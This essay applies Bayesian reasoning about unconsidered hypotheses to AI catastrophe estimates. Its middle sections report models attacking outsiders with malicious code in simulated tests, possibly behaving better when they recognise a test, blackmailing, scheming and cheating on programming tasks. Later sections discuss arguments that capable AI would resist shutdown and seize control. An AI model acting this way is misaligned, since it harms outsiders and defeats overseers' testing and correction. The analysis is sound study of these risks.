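The philosopher Anna Mahtani gave a counterexample to reverse Bayesianism. A guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower. As far as the guest knows, only the landlord and one tenant, Bob, live there. The guest thinks each is equally likely to be the singer, so "the landlord is singing", "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" all have a probability of one half.

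The guest then realizes that there might be another tenant. If "Bob" and "the landlord" stay equally probable, "a tenant" has to become more probable than "the landlord", because it now covers two people. The guest can keep both old ratios only by giving the other tenant a probability of zero. So if reverse Bayesianism applies to every claim the guest had considered, it rules out taking the new possibility seriously.

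Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson described a case where a new idea changes how well an old hypothesis explains the evidence. Someone's partner claims to be working late but is seen entering their best friend's house, so the person suspects an affair. Then somebody suggests that the two might be planning a surprise birthday party, and an affair seems less likely relative to the idea that they are just good friends.

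Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability is 0.1 for an affair and 0.9 for friendship, and that the evidence has a probability of 0.5 if there is an affair but only 0.01 if they are friends. The odds are then 0.05 to 0.009, more than five to one in favour of an affair. If thinking of the party raises the probability of the evidence given friendship to 0.1, the odds become 0.05 to 0.09, and friendship is more probable. The odds changed without any new observation, because the original 0.01 left out an important way for friends to behave like this.

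Wenmackers and Romeijn have a partial defence. They identify a hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to observations, so a friendship hypothesis that gives an observation a probability of 0.01 is different from one that gives it 0.1. In their system, a new hypothesis also comes out of the catch-all and is incompatible with all the old ones, so "A tenant is singing" would not be listed separately from "Bob is singing".

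But people usually state theories in words and estimate the likelihoods by imagining ways each theory could be true. A new idea may be a rival to the old theories or a version of one of them, and the rule is safe only if it is a rival. Romanovskiy constructed two more counterexamples and concluded that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but can still be part of a general procedure for revising beliefs.

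### Newer models in tests like AISI's

AISI's follow-up to the July 2026 test produced a case of this kind. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a cybersecurity challenge that a model might try to solve by attacking outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs. Later Claude models did so much less often, in 1 percent of runs for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. In replays of the original incident, however, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still often attacked, and only Opus 5.5 never did.

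The later models also suspected much more often that the scenarios were testing their alignment, or whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell whether the later models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they more often recognised the test.

In his reply to Teller, Shimony discussed a similar disagreement, in which two honest investigators may give the same result different likelihoods because one suspects a bias in how the sample was chosen. He thought they should check for that particular bias, after which they would usually agree. AISI's researchers did this kind of check by reading the models' reasoning and asking them afterwards what the test was for. The check showed that the suspicion was reasonable, but not how much recognising the test had affected the models' behaviour.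 Shimony also warned against letting suspicions of unspecified biases undermine every experiment, but the suspicion here is quite specific.

Consider a tester who has not yet thought of test recognition. The evidence is that later Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5 in the simulated scenarios, and the tester has three hypotheses:

- Safer: the later models are less inclined to attack outsiders, both in tests and in real use.
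- Unchanged: they are as inclined to attack as Mythos 5 in both settings, and something incidental, such as a practical obstacle in the scenarios, stopped them.
- Catch-all: neither of these is true.

Practical obstacles can matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these scenarios, but its reasoning was mostly about practical barriers. The later Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which fits the "unchanged" hypothesis less well.

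Suppose the priors are 0.4 for "safer", 0.4 for "unchanged" and 0.2 for the catch-all, and the likelihoods on the two named hypotheses are 0.8 and 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative. They also give the catch-all a definite prior and leave only x open, which the vocal version permits but Wenmackers and Romeijn did not recommend. The posterior of "safer" is

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.08 + 0.2x)

which is 0.80 if x is 0 and 0.53 if x is 1.

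The tester now thinks of a further hypothesis, test recognition: the later models would attack as often as Mythos 5 in real use, but they behave better when they recognise a test. It gets a prior of 0.1, taken from the catch-all, and a likelihood of 0.8. The posterior of "safer" becomes

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.1x)

and now lies between 0.55 and 0.67.

| | Before naming test recognition | After |
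|---|---|---|
| Posterior of "safer" | 0.53–0.80 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Posterior of "unchanged" | 0.13–0.20 | 0.14–0.17 |
| Posterior of test recognition | part of the catch-all | 0.14–0.17 |
| Posterior of the catch-all | 0–0.33 | 0–0.17 |
| Odds of "safer" to "unchanged" | 4:1 | 4:1 |

The range narrows because half of the old catch-all now has a definite likelihood of 0.8, so the old x must be between 0.4 and 0.9. The silent version would give "safer" a probability of 0.80 before the change and 0.67 after it, the top of the range in each case.

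Naming a hypothesis doesn't always reduce the uncertainty. The tester overlooked an obvious explanation, and might take that as a sign that the catch-all's prior had been too low all along. Suppose the tester raises the prior of the remaining catch-all from 0.1 to 0.3 and scales down the priors of the three named hypotheses in proportion. The posterior of "safer" then lies between 0.37 and 0.67, a wider range than at the start, even though the odds of "safer" to "unchanged" are still four to one.

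Those odds also depend on how the tester worded the hypotheses. Suppose "unchanged" had meant only that the later models are no safer in real use. Test recognition would then be a version of "unchanged". If it makes up 0.1 of the 0.4 prior on "unchanged", the likelihood of the result under "unchanged" rises from 0.2 to 0.35. The odds fall from 4:1 to about 2.3:1, and the probability of "safer" ends up between 0.48 and 0.70.

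The original wording keeps the ratio at 4:1, but people may care about a different comparison. A company deciding whether to use one of the later models wants to know how it will behave outside tests, and "unchanged" and test recognition both imply that it will be no safer there than Mythos 5. The odds of "safer" against the named alternatives combined fell from 4:1 to 2:1 when the tester thought of test recognition.

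More runs of the same scenarios would do little to distinguish "safer" from test recognition if both keep predicting the results equally well. The models' suspicions are more informative, because only test recognition requires the later models to notice tests often. If the rise in suspicion was certain under test recognition and had a probability of 0.5 under "safer", the odds favoring "safer" over test recognition would fall from 4:1 to 2:1. A test that the models could not distinguish from real use would be more informative still, because test recognition predicts that the attacks would return.

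## Why claims of AI catastrophe are open on both sides

Most people who argue about AI risk want to know what will happen, and H is only a step towards that. Let D be the claim that AI causes a catastrophe, here meaning that AI systems kill humanity or permanently take control from it. D is an outcome claim, which states a result and leaves open what brings it about. A theory such as H, R or the wave theory of light instead describes how something works, so we can ask what to expect if it is true. Many theories about AI allow a catastrophe, and most of them also allow its absence.

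In Salmon's case, every theory that nobody had thought of was a way for the wave theory to be false. But an unknown theory about AI might make a catastrophe either likely or unlikely, so both D and its negation could come true in ways nobody has thought of. The restaurant inspector would face the same situation with the claim that a diner will fall ill tonight. If the kitchen is neither careful nor careless in the way the inspector assumed, the diner may fall ill or stay healthy for a reason the inspector has never heard of.

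Leaving the catch-all off the list can only make H look more probable than it should, but it can make D look either more or less probable.

### The risk as a weighted average

Exactly one of H, R and C is true, so a catastrophe would have to happen with H true, with R true or with C true. These cases exclude each other, and their probabilities add up:

P(D|E) = P(D and H|E) + P(D and R|E) + P(D and C|E)

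Each term is the posterior of a hypothesis multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe if that hypothesis is true. Suppose that once we know which hypothesis is true, the evidence tells us nothing more about whether a catastrophe will happen. Then

P(D|E) = P(D|H) × P(H|E) + P(D|R) × P(R|E) + P(D|C) × P(C|E)

With x = 1, the posteriors after the July 2026 incident were 0.28 for H, 0.17 for R and 0.56 for the catch-all, C. Let P(D|H) be 0.5, since people might still contain systems with conflicting aims, and let P(D|R) be 0.01. Like the earlier inputs, these are illustrative. H then contributes 0.14 to the risk and R almost nothing, so the total is about 0.14 + 0.56 × P(D|C). This is 0.14 if P(D|C) is 0, 0.42 if it is 0.5, and 0.70 if it is 1.

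Before the incident, the same inputs gave a risk of 0.11, 0.21 or 0.31. The incident raises the risk only slightly if unlisted theories are harmless, but more than doubles it if they are all fatal. The likelihood ratio of D against not-D is 1.4 in the first case and 5.2 in the second, while the ratio of H against not-H is 1.5 in both.

The table adds other values of x.

| x | Posterior of C | Risk if P(D\|C) = 0 | Risk if P(D\|C) = 0.5 | Risk if P(D\|C) = 1 |
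|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The top row is also the result of leaving the catch-all off the list. Including the catch-all lowers the risk below 0.32 if P(D|C) is less than 0.32, and raises it if P(D|C) is greater. In each row, the gap between the lowest and highest risk equals the posterior of C.

The assumption behind the formula holds for the catch-all when x is 1. An average of probabilities can be 1 only if all of them are 1, so every theory in the catch-all predicts the incident equally well and their relative weights stay the same. At lower values of x, the incident can change P(D|C). Suppose the catch-all contains two equally probable theories. One assigns a probability of 0.9 to the incident and 0.6 to a catastrophe, and the other assigns 0.1 to each. P(D|C) rises from 0.35 to 0.55 after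 the incident, because the incident favours the more dangerous theory. The middle row of the table should therefore use the value of P(D|C) after the incident.

### Bad surprises by default

Much of the public dispute about AI catastrophe can be read as a disagreement about P(D|C), although neither camp describes it in terms of a catch-all.

The essay *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* comes close to discussing the catch-all hypothesis directly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Alice gives a catastrophe a high probability because every plausible scenario she knows of ends in one. Bob replies that she should lower her estimate because people are bad at predicting new technology. According to the essay, the two may be equally uncertain and disagree only about what happens when predictions fail. In aviation,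 success is the default, because an accident usually takes several independent failures at once. A new computer program will fail by default, since its first version tends to have several bugs and any one of them can crash it. Similarly, if a company's head of security thinks its systems are insecure, the possibility that this person doesn't understand them is not reassuring.

The essay describes a case in which the probability of catastrophe is 0.99 under someone's model of AI. The person thinks the model is almost certainly wrong, but lowers the estimate only to 0.90. If "almost certainly" means a probability of 0.9, the risk when the model is wrong must be 0.89, since 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.90. A second person with the same model and the same doubts who put that risk at 0.01 would arrive at an overall estimate of 0.11. The essay mentions a real discussion in which the two sides put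 the risk at 10 and 90 percent, and a disagreement about the risk when the model is wrong is enough to produce such a gap.

One reader objected that failure is the default only under a particular model of AI, and that sceptics dispute that model. The essay's author agreed that the claim needs a model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superhuman AI would be catastrophic in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they think the future of AI is hard to predict except for "one easy call": anyone who builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives the argument step by step. To finish long and complicated projects, an AI has to keep pursuing its target despite obstacles. Almost any target is easier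 to reach with more resources and without interference, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal. Developers grow these systems through training and have no reliable way to instil a particular goal. If a system far more capable than people ends up with a goal that leaves out human survival, it will use the planet for other purposes.

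MIRI accepts that nobody can predict the specifics, but argues that this is no reason for optimism because most goals such a system could have would be very bad for us. Treating good and bad outcomes as equally likely would be like giving a lottery ticket a 50 percent chance of winning because it either wins or loses. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

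This reasoning can cover possibilities that nobody has described. A person playing against the chess program Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. Measurements of how strongly mass curves space similarly constrained a whole class of gravitational theories, including ones that nobody had written down. MIRI's argument covers every theory in which an AI is much more capable than people, pursues long-term goals and is indifferent to human survival. If the argument is sound, catastrophe is likely under all of them.

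But many of those theories are versions of H. To that extent, MIRI's argument is a reason to raise P(H) and P(D|H). The catch-all also includes theories on which misconduct persists but never gets worse, which the argument hardly addresses, and theories on which today's systems are harmless but their successors, built by other methods, are not. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this last possibility in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement. They warn that lessons from current models may stop applying once AI systems modify themselves or developers adopt a new kind of algorithm.

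P(D|C) therefore depends on how much of the catch-all's probability lies in MIRI's class. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 0.95 on theories in the class and 0.05 on the others. If 90 percent of the catch-all's probability lies in the class, P(D|C) is 0.86, and if 10 percent does, it is 0.14. MIRI's argument supports the 0.95 but does not establish what percentage of the probability lies in the class.

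### Correction by default

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a much more optimistic default in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as continuous with past technologies and expect people to be able to control it. They describe what they consider the median outcome and do not try to estimate probabilities. A median outcome without a catastrophe is compatible with any probability of catastrophe below one half, so we cannot infer from it what they think P(D|C) is.

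Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons suggest a low value. The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes Narayanan as saying that an AI system's power depends partly on the environment in which people deploy it, and "that environment is something that we control". An AI with an unforeseen fault would still need access to computers, money or people to do great harm, and organisations can limit that access without knowing what the fault is. They also make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk, an approach that suits dangers nobody has predicted.

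*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that *AI as Normal Technology* concludes too quickly from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI belongs with past technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. The 2026 essay still suggests that the earlier work's policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, put more weight on engineering. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they point out that cars, planes and electricity became safer because people built successive versions, used them and fixed what went wrong. They think language models have followed the same pattern, with OpenAI's models becoming much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as the company released them, observed problems and patched them, without any general solution to alignment. Engineers can repair a fault they did not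 foresee, so this argument also applies beyond the named theories.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that repeated repair works only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, because engineers can then learn from mistakes. Once an AI would succeed if it tried, every safeguard has to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They give the example of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in a similar middle range, where they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can still observe problems and adjust.

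The July 2026 incident fits that picture quite well, because a reviewer caught the malicious code and later Claude models attacked less often in simulations. But those models also suspected tests more often, and developers can repair only the faults they see. MIRI argues that a system's good behaviour when it has no real chance of taking over is a poor guide to its behaviour when it does. A long middle period would help only if the dangerous behaviour appeared during it.

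The record of successful repair is a weaker reason for optimism when estimating P(D|C), because it mainly supports R, and R is false if C is true. In that case, either serious misconduct has some other source or engineers fail to find and repair some of the faults. Someone who argues for a low P(D|C) must therefore explain what else would prevent a catastrophe. AI systems might be limited in what they can reach, or they might never become powerful enough to cause one.

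### Friendly behaviour and alien drives

Both camps also cite the behaviour of current models as evidence. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as an early version of Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They think one would expect such cases if AI systems have strange drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness, but not if it were easy to make AI systems nice.

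Those two theories do not cover all the possibilities. Barnett and colleagues offer a third, that the models have human drives, since people also blackmail, cheat and hold antisemitic views. They think the cases favour human drives over alien ones. Human drives would not by themselves make a catastrophe unlikely, because an AI with ordinary human failings and superhuman power could still be dangerous. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone willing to create superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AI systems that are morally similar to humans.

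They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat the models' usual good behaviour as almost no evidence. When a coworker brings homemade cookies to the office, we can imagine many sinister motives, but nobody suspects poison without specific evidence of a plot. That trust is reasonable because we know from long experience of coworkers that poisoners are rare. We have no such experience of systems more capable than ourselves, so we need another basis for the prior. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that training selects for friendly behaviour, so models would probably show it whatever their underlying drives.

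If misconduct is evidence for alien drives, its absence must be evidence against them, however slight. Suppose a conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong if the drives are alien and 1 in 10,000 if AI systems are easy to make nice. One bad conversation favours alien drives by ten to one. One good conversation lowers the odds of alien drives by less than a tenth of one percent, but a thousand independent ones would more than halve them. Conversations with the same model are not independent, so the real effect would be smaller. Good conversations are also weak evidence of how a model would behave in conditions that ordinary users never create.

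### Counting possible aims

MIRI's lottery comparison could be used to estimate P(D|C) without knowing which theories the catch-all contains. If most possible aims for a powerful AI are fatal to humanity, perhaps an unforeseen future with such an AI is probably fatal too. In another part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why training might not rule out the fatal aims. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to prefer red barns, smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. All of these preferences produce a red barn during training, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a more capable system.

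*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes a related argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had suggested that there are "more" schemers than well-behaved models for training to find, because a schemer can have almost any goal while a well-behaved model needs fairly specific ones. Belrose and Pope responded with an argument of the same form that leads to a false conclusion.

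One example is a neural network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. The network was trained on only 992 problems. Nearly all the assignments that get those 992 right give wrong answers almost everywhere else. Counting assignments therefore implies that the network will fail on new problems, but networks trained like this do learn to add. Larger networks can represent even more wrong assignments, yet they usually do better on new problems than smaller ones.

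The bad solutions are also within reach. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Even so, in one experiment ordinary training reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new examples. Training evidently favours some solutions over others by an enormous factor, which simply counting the solutions leaves out.

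The chance that training produces a safe aim depends on how likely each aim is, as well as on how many aims are safe. Suppose only one in a million possible aims is compatible with human survival. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of a safe aim is one in a million. If training is ten million times as likely to produce any given safe aim as any given unsafe one, the chance is 91 percent. MIRI's lottery analogy leaves the same gap between the share of safe aims and the chance of getting one. Most tickets lose, but this determines the odds for a particular ticket only because every ticket is equally likely to win.

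Giving equal probability to every possibility also has an older problem, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle with its corners on the circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one chooses it:

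- Picking both end points at random gives 1/3.
- Picking a random point along a radius, and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius, gives 1/2.
- Picking a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint gives 1/4.

Each method treats a different quantity as equally likely to take any value. The word "random" does not determine an answer until someone specifies the process. Similarly, the probability that an AI has a given aim depends on whether one spreads probability evenly over goals, computer programs or the settings of a neural network. Training need not sample evenly from any of these.

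One good reply from defenders of counting is to weight the possibilities. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, several people argued that training favours simple solutions and that a count should reflect this, much as Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to shorter programs. A weighted count does not predict that networks will fail at addition, because the rule for adding is far simpler than a list of arbitrary answers. One commenter thought human-friendly aims would still be outweighed, because they are more complicated than most of the alternatives. But the result then depends on how training weights possible aims, which nobody has measured.

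The other reply is that tests can reveal less about scheming than about addition. A network that has only memorised its examples fails on new problems, but a capable schemer would pass new tests because behaving well would serve its hidden goal. The success of networks on new examples therefore shows that counting alone is unreliable, but not that scheming is rare.

Belrose and Pope went further and concluded that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument for a high probability is not enough to justify such a low one, but they had other reasons. One was evidence that neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas scheming would require a sudden change of behaviour in response to subtle cues. AISI's findings make this reason less reassuring, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1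 behaved much worse in replays of the July incident than in the new scenarios. This difference shows that a model's behaviour can vary a great deal between broadly similar tasks, though it does not show scheming.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which another commenter raised, gives some support to each side. They trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. The AI had acquired an unintended aim that fitted its training perfectly, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, and a small correction removed it, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But the researchers could make that correction only because they had thought to distinguish reaching the coin from going right.

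The discussion of the 2026 essay ended closer to agreement than it began. Its author argued that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution regularly produces intelligent animals with legs. A critic maintained that friendly systems would be a vanishingly small fraction of all possible superintelligent neural networks, but agreed that almost all the work is finding out how training changes the odds. The author conceded that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how people train AI systems.

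Even a good weighting of aims would not be enough to determine P(D|C), because the catch-all consists of theories about AI, not aims, and some of those theories may imply that AI systems have no stable aims. Counting the theories is no better, because the result depends on how finely each outcome is divided. Someone who lists ten ways for an unknown fault to kill everyone and a single entry for "people cope" will get a high risk, but dividing up the ways of coping instead would give a low one.

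A more promising use of a list is to weigh each entry on its merits. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) describes various hypotheses about what goals AI systems will have, explains why each is plausible, and tries to quantify how likely each is. Naming a hypothesis removes it from the catch-all and allows it to be given its own probability of catastrophe, which can be criticized just as P(D|H) and P(D|R) can. How much remains in the catch-all depends on how complete the list is, and Kokotajlo asks readers which important considerations are missing.

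## Can we estimate how much we have failed to think of?

The history of science gives indirect evidence of how complete lists of theories usually are, although nobody can compare a list with the theories missing from it. Earlier scientists often thought they had considered every serious possibility, and we can now check whether they had. The philosopher Kyle Stanford did this in a 2006 book and concluded that present scientists, like earlier ones, are probably overlooking good theories.

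### Stanford's induction

Stanford was concerned with arguments by elimination, in which scientists rule out every explanation they can think of but one and accept that one. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor. If one of five suspects must have done it and the evidence clears four, the fifth is guilty. This works because the detective knows who all the suspects are. Stanford argued that scientists who study the structure of matter or the remote past cannot be confident that they have considered every possibility.

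*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises one of Stanford's cases, Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin thought that parts of a parent's body give off particles that produce similar parts in the offspring, so that the parent's features cause the offspring's. He did not consider the explanation that later biologists accepted, that both have a common cause in hereditary material the parent carries and passes on. Stanford found similar gaps in the work of Francis Galton and August Weismann. Weismann, for example, never thought of a way for specialised cells to contain full copies of an organism's hereditary information.

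Stanford chose biology because he expected overlooked alternatives to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. He counted the overlooked theories as serious because later scientists accepted them. From these cases he inferred that scientists today probably also miss theories that their evidence supports as strongly as the accepted one. Unlike de Canson's physicist, who reasoned from the number of failed theories, Stanford reasoned from what scientists had failed to imagine.

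Ruhmkorff later put the argument in Bayesian terms in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2015). If there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best named one, the catch-all should be at least about as probable as the best named theory. Eliminating all the other named theories then leaves only these two hypotheses, and the probability of the best named theory cannot be more than about 0.5. In the running example, with priors of 0.2 for H, 0.6 for R and 0.2 for C, evidence that ruled out R and did not distinguish H from C would leave H and C at 0.5 each.

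### What the historical cases show

The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that Stanford's cases show what three individuals missed during about 25 years of early research on heredity. The scientific community was small, and it found the missing theories fairly soon by historical standards. A larger community with more time might miss much less.

Ruhmkorff also argues that Stanford's cases may show that people are bad at noticing unconceived theories when there are some, but not that such theories usually exist. Similarly, a poor record of spotting tigers does not show that there are always tigers nearby.

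The sample is also biased. Stanford's cases are all theories that scientists have since discarded, and scientists usually replace a discarded theory with a new one rather than one they had already rejected. Nearly every discarded theory will therefore turn out to have had a rival that nobody had thought of. To find out how often theories in general have such rivals, we would also have to examine theories that scientists still accept. But nobody can say whether those have unconceived rivals, so we can count only cases that support Stanford's conclusion.

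Magnus questions whether the later theory was as well supported at the time as the one scientists accepted. In 1785 physicists had observed only objects that moved far more slowly than light, and for these Newton's mechanics and Einstein's special relativity make almost the same predictions. Special relativity fitted the evidence, but by the standards of the day it would have looked like a sceptical fantasy, much as the idea that we live in a computer simulation looks to most people now. Magnus concludes that Stanford's argument applies case by case, casting doubt on a theory if scientists reached it by eliminating alternatives and had no good reason to think their list was complete.

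These criticisms defeat the general conclusion, but they do little to help someone defend H. Research on the aims of AI systems is at an early stage, like research on heredity in Darwin's time, so a defender can't reply that a mature science has had longer to search. Magnus defends the reasoning of physicists in 1785, but their theory was still wrong. Someone who wants the probability of H to match how often such theories turn out to be true also has to allow for that kind of error.

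### Ducks and rabbits

Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* drops the induction from history. An estimate of how probable the evidence is if a theory is false can jump when somebody thinks of a new alternative. Rowbottom asks why anyone should be confident that today's estimates would still hold if we knew all the alternatives.

In his example, rabbits died out long ago and nobody has heard of them. In 1850, archaeologists excavating an ancient civilisation in Spain and Portugal find pictures they take to be ducks in temples and graves. They conclude that the civilisation held ducks sacred, though they are puzzled to find so few duck bones. Then someone digs up the remains of a rabbit, and a young archaeologist realises that all the pictures could show rabbits, with ears where everyone had seen a bill.

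If the two readings start out equally plausible and fit the pictures equally well, neither can have a probability above one half. Finding more pictures in the same style would not have helped the archaeologists discover this, and their confidence in the duck theory might have grown with each one. They had also recorded their evidence as "pictures of ducks", a description that assumed the theory.

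Rowbottom extends the worry to the likelihoods on named theories. A theory often makes no prediction until someone builds a model from it, and physicists took more than a century after Newton to learn how much his mechanics could explain. A theory may therefore look worse than its rival only because nobody has worked out its consequences. This problem also affects Salmon's comparison of named theories, even though the catch-all cancels out of it. In the running example, the likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.1 could both change as people work out what H and R imply, since both are far less developed than Newton's mechanics.

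Rowbottom can make this challenge to anyone who claims a high probability for a theory, without showing that unconceived alternatives exist. For the same reason, the challenge gives no estimate of how probable the catch-all is.

### When a failed search is evidence

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* that, under certain assumptions, a theory becomes more probable when scientists have looked hard for an alternative to it and found none. They had in mind theories such as string theory, which experiments cannot yet test directly.

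The theorem concerns whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. It does not concern truth, because anyone can produce endless theories with the same predictions by adding meaningless parts to an existing one. For the theorem, a rival must satisfy the accepted theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiment. Nobody knows how many such rivals there are, found or unfound, so the number gets a probability distribution. The theorem has five assumptions:

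- Once we know the number of rivals, a failed search tells us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.
- More rivals never make a search more likely to fail, and a harder problem never makes it less likely to fail.
- More rivals never make it more likely that the theory scientists have found is adequate.
- For at least two numbers that both have some probability, the smaller number makes both an adequate theory and a failed search strictly more probable.

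The fourth assumption reflects the fact that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory from several that fit the data.

For the proof, let y_i be the probability that there are i rivals, t_i the probability that the theory is adequate if there are i rivals, and f_i the probability that the search fails if there are i rivals. At a fixed level of difficulty, take the probability that the theory is adequate and the search fails, and subtract the product of the two separate probabilities. The result equals the sum, over every pair of numbers with i smaller than k, of

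y_i × y_k × (t_i − t_k) × (f_i − f_k)

Neither bracket can be negative, because having fewer rivals never makes an adequate theory or a failed search less probable. The last assumption guarantees that at least one term is positive, so the sum is positive. Adequacy and a failed search therefore occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. Averaging over the levels of difficulty does not change this.

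Suppose the theory has either no rivals or many, with equal probability. If the theory is adequate with probability 0.9 when there are no rivals and 0.2 when there are many, its overall probability of being adequate is 0.55. A search for rivals is certain to fail if there are none, and fails with probability 0.4 if there are many. After a failed search, the probability that there are no rivals rises from 0.5 to 0.71, and the probability that the theory is adequate rises from 0.55 to 0.70.

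The search may also have failed because the problem was too hard. Suppose there is an even chance that the problem is too hard for present scientists, in which case they would find no rivals even if many existed. The failed search then raises the probability that the theory is adequate only from 0.55 to 0.61, and the probability that the problem is too hard from 0.50 to 0.59. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search can support the second explanation, that the problem is too hard, more than it supports the theory.

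The theorem holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as they are not certain of it. But it does not establish how large the effect is, which depends on the starting probabilities. Dawid and colleagues also show that someone can be almost sure there are only a few rivals and yet their expected number of rivals can be infinite, if the small remaining probability is spread widely enough over larger and larger numbers. An estimate of the expected number of missing theories can therefore be a very poor guide to the probability that any are missing.

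They suggest taking the starting probabilities from the record of similar theories in the same field. If theories of a certain kind have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and the next theory of that kind may have few as well. For example, from the 1980s particle physicists believed that only the Higgs mechanism could account for their data and expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to confirm it. They had no such confidence in any particular version of the mechanism.

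### Putting a probability on unknown explanations

*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, by Dawid and the physicist James Wells, assigns explicit numbers to unknown explanations. According to supersymmetry, every known particle has a heavier partner, and the low-energy version puts these partners within reach of particle colliders. The model estimates how probable the low-energy version was before and after the LHC failed to find any partners.

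Much of the support for supersymmetry comes from its connection with grand unification, the theory that three of the forces of nature are a single force at very high energies. The measured strengths of the three forces become nearly equal when physicists extrapolate them to those energies. In the model, this result is certain if supersymmetry and grand unification are both true, and a one-in-a-thousand coincidence if neither is.

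The model then adds the hypothesis that some other viable theory explains the meeting, although nobody has been able to suggest one. It gives this hypothesis a likelihood of one, so we don't have to estimate how probable the evidence would be on an unknown theory, only how probable it is that such a theory exists.

Dawid and Wells estimate this from how often new theories succeed. Their neutral physicist believes that one in 40 theories as promising as supersymmetry would turn out to be viable, and gives an unknown explanation the same prior, 0.025. An optimist about present theories halves that figure and a pessimist doubles it. For the neutral physicist, the probability of the meeting if both theories are false is

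0.975 × 0.001 + 0.025 × 1 = 0.026

The likelihood ratio for the two theories together against neither is therefore about 38, rather than the 1,000 it would have been without the unknown explanation. Making the coincidence a million times less probable would raise the ratio only to 40. Dawid and Wells similarly argue that the exact size of an even more striking coincidence in particle physics hardly matters, because it is seldom wise to put the chance of an unknown explanation below 1 percent.

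| | Optimist | Neutral | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of an unknown explanation | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio from the meeting of the forces | 74 | 38 | 20 |
| Probability of supersymmetry before the LHC | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Probability of supersymmetry after the LHC | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The fall after the LHC is moderate for two reasons. In the model, the LHC would have even odds of finding nothing if supersymmetry were true, because some versions of the theory have partner particles too heavy for it to detect. The LHC also found that the Higgs particle was fairly light, as supersymmetry predicts.

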